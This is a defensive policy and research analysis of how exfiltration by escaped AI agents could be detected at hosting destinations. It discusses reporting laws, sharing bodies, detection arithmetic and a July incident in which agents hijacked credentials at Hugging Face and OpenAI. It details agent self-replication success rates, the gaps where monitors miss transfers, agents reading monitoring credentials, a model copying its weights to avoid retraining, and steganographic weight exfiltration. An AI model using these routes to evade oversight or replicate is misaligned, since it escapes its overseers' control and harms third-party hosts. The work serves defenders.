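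New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act's language on deception, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), closely matches California's. If New York's definition also excludes an incident like July's, the shorter deadline wouldn't apply to it.

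These reports also go to the state, not to the host storing the stolen files. New York's regulator may pass them to other government bodies. California publishes only summaries, which must leave out trade secrets and anything that would harm a developer's cybersecurity. A developer could therefore comply without telling a storage company that the developer's agents were using a customer's account.

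Hosts can report voluntarily, because both states must let members of the public use the reporting system. A state office is a governmental entity under the Stored Communications Act, though, so a host could describe what had happened but couldn't attach the customer's records without consent or another exception. It could legally send the same records to the developer.

EU law comes closer to covering exfiltration, which California's law largely misses, though the duty to report still falls on the developer. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, specifies an initial report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including a model copying out its own weights.

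The EU's NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law, requires cloud companies to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident affecting their services. Such rules address events like Hugging Face's break-in, but usually not a customer's account receiving someone else's stolen files, because the host's own service keeps working normally.

### Arguments over wider sharing

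In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

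The main argument for more sharing between companies is speed. On 1 November, 35 business groups urged Congress to renew CISA 2015 for ten years. They argued that AI now finds and exploits flaws so quickly that defenders' success depends on how fast they exchange information, and that companies share faster when they know they are legally safe. The July timeline supports the argument about speed but is weaker evidence for the one about legal safety, because the law was in force at the time and most of the services involved had apparently noticed nothing to share.

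Daniel wants Congress to renew the law unchanged for a few years and then update it for AI. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share. An update could at least settle whether a developer may receive a description of what its own agent uploaded.

Under US law, a host may give customer records to a private organisation but not freely to a government one, which would help the independent monitors that Bollinger and colleagues propose. The monitors could lose this advantage if the government gave them official duties. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private non-profit, was a governmental entity because of the powers Congress had given it.

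Civil-liberties groups see the same distinction as a loophole. If a host can give records to a company that then passes them to the police, investigators may get information without the court order they would otherwise need. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed CISA 2015 before it passed, arguing that its definitions were vague and its legal immunity too broad. Senator Rand Paul, who has blocked a long renewal, wants the bill to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, a concern that has little to do with threat indicators.

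A developer that asks a host which account received files from its network could be looking for an escaped AI agent, or for an employee who sent documents to a journalist or regulator. The host would see the same thing in both cases. Even confirming that an account received the files could expose a whistleblower, and in the US the host could do so without a court reviewing the request.

A host can reduce this risk by asking for evidence that a program made the upload, such as the agent's commands and their times. The developer could also send the size and hash of each file it believes was taken, and the host could confirm only the matches. This would keep the rest of the account private, though a US court might still treat confirming a hash as disclosing something about the contents. If the developer couldn't show that an agent was involved, the host could preserve the files and wait for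 a court order.

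## Destinations that nobody watches

A host can preserve an agent's files only if it has them and knows they are there. Coverage, the share of landing points where someone is able and willing to notice exfiltration, varies widely between the five kinds of landing point. Nobody has measured it, so the entries in this table are judgements based on the incidents and defences described so far.

| Landing point | Who could notice | Defences that apply | What remains unseen |
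|---|---|---|---|
| Newly opened account | The provider; payment and phone companies | All four | Light use that looks like any other small customer's |
| Account taken over | The provider; the real customer | Abuse detection, canary logins and takedowns; identity checks only if the provider repeats them | Activity that resembles the customer's own |
| Open public service | The operator, readers and crawlers | Public watching and takedowns; abuse detection if the operator does any | Posts nobody reads, and who downloaded them |
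| Hacked machine | Its owner; the cloud or internet provider | Decoys and takedowns; abuse detection mainly in rented clouds | Most activity on home and office machines |
| Privately owned hardware | The person who bought it | None after the material arrives; public watching may catch it beforehand | Almost everything |

The best-covered landing point is the newly opened account, which the July agents seldom needed.

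### Hacked machines

A May 2026 experiment by Palisade Research is the clearest demonstration of an agent spreading without signing up for anything. Air and colleagues gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a deliberately vulnerable web application, find login details and copy a model to the machine behind it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused.

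| Model | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, while the GPT and Claude models copied Qwen's weights.

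Breaking in was easier than copying. The 122-billion-parameter model gained full control of the target in 64% of these runs, but often failed to start copying. Many failures came from transfers timing out or the agent running out of room for its working notes, which better software could fix. But the test was also easier than a real attack, because the researchers gave the agent its target's address and each application held login details that real ones rarely expose. The researchers think the main obstacle is probably finding a suitable machine on the real internet, which they didn't test.

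Copies of the 122-billion-parameter model then attacked further targets, succeeding in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. Producing one successor takes about 17 attempts on average at a 6% success rate, but between one and two at 81%. A copy gets fewer attempts if the machine's owner notices it quickly, so even patchy monitoring could stop a weak agent from spreading, but it would do much less against a strong one.

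Sign-up checks would not have affected any of these runs, because the agent opened no accounts and the researchers were the cloud companies' customers.

That leaves the machine's owner and the cloud provider to notice the copy. Each successful copy of the largest model involved about 119 GB of weights, new model-serving software and heavy use of graphics processors. These signs are visible, but they may not stand out at AI companies, which move models and start servers every day. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a 2024 median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Detection is even less likely on machines in homes and small offices, where often nobody is looking for intruders.

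### Smaller GPU clouds

After the July break-in, Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, warned about "neoclouds". These companies rent out graphics processors (GPUs) but are smaller than Amazon's or Google's clouds. According to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, he wrote that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity, and he expected the next agents that successfully go rogue to try to take one over and run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially, and he urged companies with strong security models to help them.

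Good evidence supports the first part of the warning. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, spent April to July testing 32 clusters at 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes several providers that failed to keep customers apart. At one, the testers controlled two customer accounts and used one to run commands in the other's environment. At another, a monitoring system exposed the activity of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The testers relied on configuration mistakes and known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years.

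These are failures of isolation rather than of abuse detection, but a company running software two years out of date, as one of these providers was, probably isn't searching its network for subtle intrusions either. The monitoring data also showed many idle processors, and customers are less likely to notice someone else using a machine when they aren't using it themselves.

The testers had trouble getting some providers to act, and when a provider ignored them or argued, they told its customers and investors. Within the 90 days allowed, every provider either fixed its problems or confirmed in writing that it was doing so. Together was the only neocloud the testers knew of that paid outsiders to report security flaws. Most of the others offered a contact address at best.

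SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, and its examples don't amount to a failure rate, but a customer has described similar problems. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of how to separate customers or secure a data centre. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that he found only one neocloud he would trust with customers' work. A provider's size isn't a complete guide to its security, because Microsoft's Azure also failed one of SemiAnalysis's software-version checks.

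By late November, breaches had reached companies that host or run AI models. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists one at Lightning AI and another at Fireworks that affected Fireworks customers Cursor, Notion and Uber. The list doesn't connect either breach to an escaped agent.

The second part of Sutskever's warning is a prediction, and the events of July support it only partly. The agents used a customer's program on Modal as a base, but their models stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and they aren't known to have looked for processors to run copies on. Taking over enough of a neocloud to run hundreds of copies would displace paying customers, who would complain. A single copy on an idle machine is more worrying because it would be harder to detect.

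The largest AI developers also rent from neoclouds. According to Nanos and colleagues, these developers take whole machines and limit what the cloud company's staff can do on them. This is sensible protection against a careless host, but it also makes the host less able to notice when an agent misuses the rented machines.

### Private hardware and distant hosts

Someone running a model on their own computer has no cloud bill and no outside company watching. Bollinger and colleagues describe the external traces of an agent run this way as "close to zero". They cite a count of 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face whose makers had weakened the models' safety training. People had downloaded these models 43.1 million times. The figure gives some idea of how much model use hosts can't see, though downloads aren't the same as running copies.

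Defenders would have to catch an escaped agent's weights on a public site before a stranger downloaded them. After that, defenders would rely on the stranger disclosing the copy, or on the copy attacking someone who noticed.

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that attempts to control AI are futile, partly because most rules stop at national borders and don't reach models that people run locally. The claim of futility goes too far for an agent acting alone, which still needs somebody else's machine, but the point about borders is stronger. A foreign host may have records good enough to notice such an agent but no interest in sharing them or acting on them. Even willing hosts would be subject to different laws on searching and disclosure.

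Palisade's demonstration spanned several countries and used machines rented from three companies. To shut down every copy, a defender would have had to persuade all three companies to help, or find and contact each machine's owner. Hosts can take days to act on a report.

### Encryption and missing records

Encryption makes watchers less likely to recognise what they see, but it doesn't lower coverage, because someone may still be watching. Weights have to be readable in a processor's memory while the model runs, but a cloud company has little reason to inspect a customer's memory.

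An operator that keeps no logs might spot a suspicious post as it arrives, but it couldn't determine later who posted it or how many people copied it. Small paste services may keep few logs to save money, and large companies sometimes keep none because customers ask them not to. Bollinger and colleagues note that some model providers let businesses switch off the recording of prompts and answers entirely, which removes the evidence that makes those providers promising places to look.

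Several providers that advertised "zero data retention" were keeping customers' data, according to the SemiAnalysis list from November. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, delisted 125 such services. Keeping this data is bad for privacy and of little use to investigators, who can't plan around records that officially don't exist.

Canary credentials partly avoid the problem, because the issuer's records don't depend on what the site where the agent left them has kept.

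### How much hardware the material needs

A stolen password can be pasted into any text box on the internet, so defenders can't watch every place it might be sent. They can instead watch the service that accepts it. A large model is different because it needs scarce hardware to run.

The processors must hold the weights and working space for the conversation in memory. Palisade's 122-billion-parameter model fitted into the 160 GB of two H100s. A one-terabyte frontier model would need at least 13 H100s for the weights alone. It would probably use 16, since servers commonly hold eight each.

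| What lands | What it needs to be useful | Approximate cost of renting that |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A service that accepts it | Nothing |
| An agent's text files | An ordinary computer and a model to call | $75 a day for a very active agent |
| 27-billion-parameter model | One A100 | $1–2 an hour |
| 122-billion-parameter model | Two H100s | $5–8 an hour |
| One-terabyte model | 16 H100s | $40–64 an hour |

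The rental prices come from Air and colleagues, except the one in the last row, which is scaled up from theirs. The $75 figure comes from Bollinger and colleagues, who assume an output of five million words or word-pieces a day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stolen data could be sent to 1,000 places and defenders watch 50 of them. A password could go to any of the 1,000, so coverage for it is 5%. If only 20 of those places can run a large model and defenders watch 15 of the 20, coverage for running a stolen model is 75%. The same defenders could therefore be nearly useless against password theft and quite good against the theft of a large model.

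Storage narrows the search much less, because a terabyte of disk space is cheap and common. Stolen weights could sit in an ordinary storage account for months before anyone ran them. Defenders who miss the arrival might still have a second chance to detect the model when somebody starts it, but each copy made in the meantime adds another place where it could be run.

The advantage is also shrinking for smaller models. Air and colleagues say that the 27-billion-parameter model, which did best of the open-weight models, is small enough to run on the newest consumer graphics cards. Only a small share of internet-facing servers had suitable processors in May, but the team expects that share to rise as models get smaller. An agent can already run a weaker model on household devices, as Zhou and Freeman showed. Because of the hardware constraint, it makes sense for now to concentrate on GPU clouds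 when the worry is a frontier model, but much less sense when it's an open-weight model that anyone can download.

### Rogue replication since 2023

Well before the July incident, researchers were describing agents that survive on their own. In 2023 METR proposed a framework called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition, which covers acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new problems "in the wild". The framework didn't require an agent to steal its own weights. One of its tasks was to build an agent that ran on OpenAI's API, much like today's personality self-replication.

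METR returned to the subject in 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which, according to Air and colleagues, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Destinations matter here because an agent that can buy or steal computing power doesn't depend on the developer that made it.

In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about two hours half the time, but that autonomous replication might require handling weeks of work. Palisade's results and the July break-in have since made that assessment out of date.

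Meanwhile, developers gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then made it a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. By May 2026, the ability to replicate would not have blocked a model's release under either policy, which leaves more of the work of catching replication to whoever runs the destination.

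It is less clear whether agents would try this unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025, although measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. The experiment shows that the behaviour can appear under pressure, but it is weak evidence of how often it would appear in normal use.

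Agents have already broken out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, but Sourbut (2026) argues in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that full escape remains hypothetical. The July campaign fell short of full escape because OpenAI could still end it by stopping the models on its own machines.

If an agent did escape fully, no single organisation could shut it down everywhere because, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, nobody has authority over the whole open internet. They recommend that organisations limit an agent's spending and its number of copies before it escapes. Those limits would work on accounts the organisation controls but not on a stranger's hacked server. They also warn that copies an organisation believes it has shut down could keep running.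 The organisation's records would then not reliably show which copies remain.

Many security specialists are calmer about these risks. The experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using agents than about agents acting alone. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports the view that familiar security measures can largely control the risks. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that rogue agents could take over the internet.

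The calmer view is persuasive about the flaws themselves, because SemiAnalysis mostly found old problems with published fixes, and Palisade's targets lacked defences that many companies already have. But nobody applies those fixes at the destinations with the worst monitoring.

### What it would take to measure coverage

An estimate of coverage has to account for how likely an agent is to use each landing point. If *p* is the chance that it would choose a particular one, then:

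coverage = the sum of *p* over every landing point where someone is able and willing to notice

Calculating this would take a list of the places that could hold or run the material, a record of who watches each one, and some evidence of how agents choose among them, and nobody appears to have all three.

Some organisations have parts of the list. Each cloud company knows its own customers and machines. SemiAnalysis says it tracks over 6,000 data-centre sites. That would help count the places able to run a frontier model, but not the hacked computers or private machines able to run a small one. Companies that scan the internet can count exposed servers but can't see whether anyone reads the servers' alerts.

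There is less evidence about which destinations agents choose. The best public record is the behaviour of the July agents, which came from one developer and were working on one test. OpenAI holds far more of that record than it has published. Test runs in a simulated internet could show whether other models also prefer leaked logins to new accounts, as long as the models didn't recognise the simulation.

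Combining all this would require competitors to cooperate. A single platform's operator can watch every participant, but Reid and colleagues note that the open internet has no such operator. They mention pooling partial data from volunteers as a possibility and say the methods are at an early stage. Volunteers would also tend to be the hosts that already watch carefully, so their average would overstate how closely other hosts watch.

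Defenders could measure part of the problem by planting harmless marked files at hosts that had agreed to a test, without warning the staff who handle abuse. This would show how often hosts that say they are watching notice the files, but it would not measure hosts that refused the test.

Another method, borrowed from counting wild animals, estimates the total number of landing points from two independent searches. If two observers find *a* and *b* landing points, with *c* on both lists, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*. For example, if one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100, of which they have found 58. In practice, both observers would probably search the same popular sites, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The formula would also miss a copy running on a computer in someone's house, which would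 be on neither list.

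## Combining destination evidence with egress telemetry

An AI developer and a hosting provider are also two observers of the same transfer, and each has records that the other lacks.

| Question | Developer's records | Host's records |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, when, and on what task? | The workload, its commands and often its reasoning, unless the agent tampered with them | When something arrived, but rarely who or what sent it |
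| Which outside account did it use? | Sometimes in the agent's commands, but not in encrypted traffic | The account and its logins |
| What arrived? | The files before encryption, if the developer logged them | Names, sizes and times, and the content if it is readable |
| Who copied it later? | Nothing | Downloads |

July's transfers didn't fit this division neatly. Much of the stolen data never crossed OpenAI's network, because hijacked Hugging Face machines uploaded it straight to a public dataset. According to OpenAI, an agent downloaded the 731 MB test file to the hijacked program on Modal, and a few hours later an agent fetched the same file into OpenAI's environment through Artifactory. A monitor that flagged only large outgoing transfers would have missed both downloads.

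### The match of 20 July

While OpenAI was still investigating the attack on its own systems, a file that agents had used to steal Artifactory's signing key led responders to the staging account on Organization 1, the storage service.

Early on 20 July, responders shut down six programs that the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from the staging account, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled.

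Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion it had announced on 16 July. It also reported that its investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence. Two unrelated intruders can find the same exposed login, and OpenAI said in its report only that this match made a single incident "possible". The staging account was similarly weak evidence because its login had also leaked publicly. The hostname was stronger evidence because it tied the attack specifically to OpenAI's network. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three.

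OpenAI told Hugging Face of the link that day, which is how Hugging Face learned who had attacked it. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and at first cut off all outbound network access for the research workloads involved. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police.

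Accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, puts first contact at around 20 July, while OpenAI says it enquired as a customer on 17 July. Both could be right if the enquiry never reached the people investigating the attack.

#### What an earlier exchange might have changed

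Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that its analysis had extracted indicators of compromise (traces such as addresses, accounts and file names that help others recognise the same intruder), but the public post didn't list any. If the staging account was among them and Hugging Face had sent it privately to the main AI developers, OpenAI could have searched its logs for the account three days before its own alert. It might then have stopped the tests before agents attacked its own systems on 19 July.

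This depends on what Hugging Face had found by 16 July, which OpenAI doesn't specify in its report. But OpenAI probably had the records needed to make the match, because it later identified the minute of the agents' first upload to Organization 1. The companies actually made the link only because OpenAI wanted some credentials cancelled.

### How much two imperfect detectors catch

Let *e* be the share of exfiltration attempts that egress monitoring catches, and *q* the share of its misses that someone at the destination catches. Then:

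share caught by either = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *q*

The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose egress monitoring catches 60% of attempts and destination monitoring catches 50%. If their misses are independent, destination monitoring catches half of the 40% that egress monitoring misses, and together they catch 60% + 20% = 80%.

If the destination instead misses 80% of what egress monitoring missed, it adds only 8 points, and the total is 68%. The destination's overall rate could still be 50%, as this table of 100 attempts shows:

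| Relationship | Caught by both | Caught only by egress | Caught only at the destination | Missed by both | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Correlated misses | 42 | 18 | 8 | 32 | 68 |
| Opposite strengths | 15 | 45 | 35 | 5 | 95 |

A host that advertises a 50% detection rate could therefore add either 8 or 35 percentage points to the combined detection rate. To find out which, testers would have to measure the host's detection rate on the attempts that egress monitoring missed.

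#### Why misses go together

Correlated misses probably happen most often when an agent uploads to a popular permitted service, because the upload looks ordinary to both the developer's gateway and the host. Small files and encryption also make detection harder for both sides. A working stolen login has the same effect, since the agent looks like a legitimate customer to the host and its traffic looks normal to the gateway. If the two companies use the same security software or the same list of suspicious addresses, they may also share its gaps.

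An agent that takes over the developer's machines may be able to tamper with their egress telemetry, but it doesn't automatically control the host's records. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but its monitoring was clearly within their reach.

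OpenAI concludes that companies need "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Its planned changes include two separate layers of network isolation, decoys that raise an alarm, and detection of unusually large transfers. These changes are sensible, but nearly all of them are inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. An outside host's records would be more independent, unless the agent had also broken into the host, as it did at Hugging Face.

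#### Where improvement helps most

The formula also shows where extra effort would do the most good. Raising *e* by ten points adds 10 × (1 − *q*) points to the total, and raising *q* by ten points adds 10 × (1 − *e*). With *e* at 60% and *q* at 20%, a ten-point improvement in egress monitoring adds eight points to the total, while the same improvement in destination monitoring adds four.

Egress monitoring might catch only 10% of passwords sent to a permitted service. Raising *q* by ten points would then add nine points to the total, slightly more than the eight from raising *e* by the same amount. Destination monitoring is therefore most valuable for the small transfers that a gateway is worst at catching.

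*q* is coverage multiplied by vigilance. If someone watches 40% of the places where the missed material lands and notices half of what arrives there, *q* is 20%. Better detectors at the hosts that already watch could at most double it.

### Narrowing the search

Together, the two sides can also find things that neither would have noticed alone. In the earlier example, ten of a million accounts were bad, and the detector flagged 90% of bad accounts and 0.1% of good ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms were true.

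Now suppose the developer's gateway recorded an unexplained upload to that host, and 200 accounts, including the agent's, received a file of about the right size in the same minute. The same detector flags the agent's account with 90% probability and flags on average 0.2 of the 199 legitimate accounts, so its precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

The detector is 900 times as likely to flag a bad account as a good one, whether it checks the whole population or only the short list, so an alarm multiplies the odds that an account is bad by 900. In the whole population those odds start at about 1 to 100,000, and an alarm raises them to about 1 to 111. On the short list they start at 1 to 199, and an alarm raises them to about 4.5 to 1.

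The result depends on whether the developer's lead is right:

| Accounts searched | Chance that the list includes the bad account | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 82% |
| 200 | 50% | 69% |
| 200 | 10% | 31% |

Even a poor lead does far better than searching everyone. These figures are again illustrative.

A short list also makes it practical to use a more sensitive detector. A detector that caught 99% of bad accounts but wrongly flagged 5% of good ones would produce 50,000 false alarms across a million accounts. On a list of 200, it would produce about ten, which one reviewer could check in under two hours.

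In practice the sizes and times may not match. The July agents split one archive into five parts before uploading it, and they sent much of their traffic through relays, which changed the source address recorded at the destination. The developer would need to extract the agent's commands as well as the gateway's records, and tell the host about the relay.

A lead from the host can be even more useful to the developer. If the host supplies the exact name of a staging account, the developer can look for it in millions of transcripts with a plain text search. This produces almost no false alarms, but it works only if the agent wrote the name where the developer logged it. Without such a lead, the developer needs another AI model to search for unknown misbehaviour, which produces many doubtful cases.

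### A workable exchange

The investigators in July needed a quick way to ask each other whether they had seen the same few things. An exchange for this could be quite small.

| Indicator | How to send it | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access token | As a hash | Both sides have the same secret, though it may have been public |
| File | As a hash | The same file arrived unchanged |
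| Staging account or hostname | Through private matching | Probably the same intruder |
| Time, size and source address of a transfer | Directly to the host concerned | A short list of accounts to check |

Hashes protect long random tokens well because nobody can guess the original, but they are weak protection for IPv4 addresses. Only about 4.3 billion of these are possible, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. Account names and hostnames are often guessable too. To compare addresses and names like these, companies could use private set intersection, the cryptographic method that Egan and Heim proposed for comparing customer lists.

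**Speed.** The July agents obtained a key to Hugging Face's private network a little over four hours after their first command there. OpenAI's new targets allow an hour between a monitor's finding and a decision. If the exchange matched hashes automatically and the host then had an hour to preserve its records and restrict the account, the sequence would take about two hours. In July, it would have finished before the agents obtained the key, but only if someone had raised an alarm at the start.

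A developer that knows which host received the files can contact it directly. Hugging Face, by contrast, didn't know whose agent it was dealing with on 16 July. A central hub could pass indicators from a host in that position to every participating developer at once. The hub should also accept reports from organisations that haven't joined. PyPI and the German wiki both removed an agent's material without alerting its developer, and a volunteer moderator is unlikely to have a contact at an AI company.

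The exchange also needs its own communication channel. By 21:06 UTC on 11 July, the agents had a working token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they could have read responders' messages there. An agent that controlled a developer's email could also ask a host what the host knew. Participants should confirm unusual requests by phoning a contact already on file.

When a developer supplies a time and a size, the host should do the search itself so that it doesn't reveal the names of the 199 innocent customers. It should share information only about matches, and only as far as the law allows. Limiting the number of queries would make it harder for a developer to search for a whistleblower, and an outside auditor could check the log of who asked what. The hub could delete unmatched hashes after a few weeks, but it would then miss incidents like the January one that Anthropic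 found seven months later.

### Sharing bodies as they stand in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the most established information-sharing arrangement among AI developers. In March 2025, members of the Forum, an industry-backed non-profit, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum's legal and technical system protects trade secrets and keeps the exchange within competition law. Members can share information about capabilities related to model autonomy, so escaped agents are at least close to the arrangement's scope.

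Members have since started to address abuse by outsiders. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to share information on Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). FDD (2026), a policy brief, calls this a strong first step but argues that wider sharing needs more explicit government oversight. The arrangement may be the closest precedent for sharing information about escaped agents, because distillers also work through accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

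The Frontier Model Forum's weakness here is that its members include only some of the relevant hosts. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of them run very large clouds, so the Forum could connect developers with some important hosts. But Hugging Face, Modal and PyPI aren't on the list, and neither are the small paste sites and link shorteners that the July agents used.

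A newer proposal would include more companies. On 4 August, an alliance of over 120 organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, lists its draft principles, which include confidential reports of incidents and near misses, timely notice to affected organisations, and governance that no single vendor can control. SAFE was still a draft in August, and some large companies were missing from the alliance when it launched in July, according to the headline of Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*.

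Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that SAFE is needed because the usual system for reporting software flaws doesn't fit agents. When a model misuses access it found, there may be nothing to patch. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. His argument applies well to the alert of 27 June, because other companies that run software like Artifactory could have learned from what OpenAI's responders found.

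Most of SAFE's planned output, such as reusable tests and detection rules, would help with later incidents. Only the promise of timely notice would help during an incident, and the draft principles set no deadline for it. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum also calls for timely notice to the right people, and cites aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow. Those industries are good guides to learning from accidents, which is a different task from matching a stolen token within minutes.

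In June, an order from President Trump created a third body, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. In July, the White House announced a coordination group of AI developers and providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It could have helped spread word of the Artifactory flaws, but its stated purpose doesn't cover hijacked accounts or stolen files.

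| Body | Participants | Main subject | Obstacle to a match like July's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI and cloud companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Most of the hosts involved aren't members |
| SAFE | An alliance of over 120 organisations | Incidents and near misses | Still a draft in August |
| US coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Software flaws | Doesn't cover accounts or stolen files |

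GitHub's secret scanning is a closer model for a live exchange than any of these, because GitHub automatically passes exposed keys to their issuers. An exchange could likewise start with tokens and add other indicators later.

The independent monitors that Bollinger and colleagues propose could also take part, and national AI safety institutes could help them get access to companies' private data. Working through monitors would be slower than direct contact between companies, but it wouldn't depend on a developer being willing to reveal that its agent had escaped.

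### Comparing the two approaches

| | Egress monitoring | Destination monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can react during the transfer | Usually starts once something has arrived |
| Prevention | Can block the transfer | Can limit later use and copying |
| Cost | Falls on the developer | Falls on hosts, often to protect someone else |
| Dependence on others | Low | High |

Egress monitoring is clearly better for prevention. Destination evidence normally comes after the loss, and a hosting provider cannot undo the disclosure of a private document. A developer that can afford only one should therefore usually secure its own network first.

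The objection is weaker when there is still time to cancel a stolen key or interrupt a large transfer.

#### Slowing the sender to help the receiver

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could gain that time. In its scenario, an intruder controls a server that runs a language model and hides pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers to users. The model chooses each word partly at random, and the intruder can encode the weights in those choices.

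One defence requires the server to use a known random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. A separate, trusted machine reruns the model with the same seed and checks whether it produces the same words. Tiny differences between computers keep some honest answers from matching exactly, so the check has to allow a small margin, and the intruder can still hide a little data within it.

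On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the data that could escape this way to under 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The researchers calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Such a delay would make late evidence from a destination much more valuable. OpenAI found July's staging account about ten days after the first upload. By then, an intruder working at the original speed would have had the entire model for more than a week, while one working at the reduced speed would have at most 5% of it, which would be of little use.

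The two defences would still leave gaps. The largest model in the tests had 30 billion parameters, so the terabyte figure is a projection. The check doesn't help if the intruder copies the weights from a backup, or if the model's intended outputs reveal them. The theft might also be hard to detect at the destination, because the recipient would look like an ordinary user collecting answers until somebody assembled the weights and ran them.

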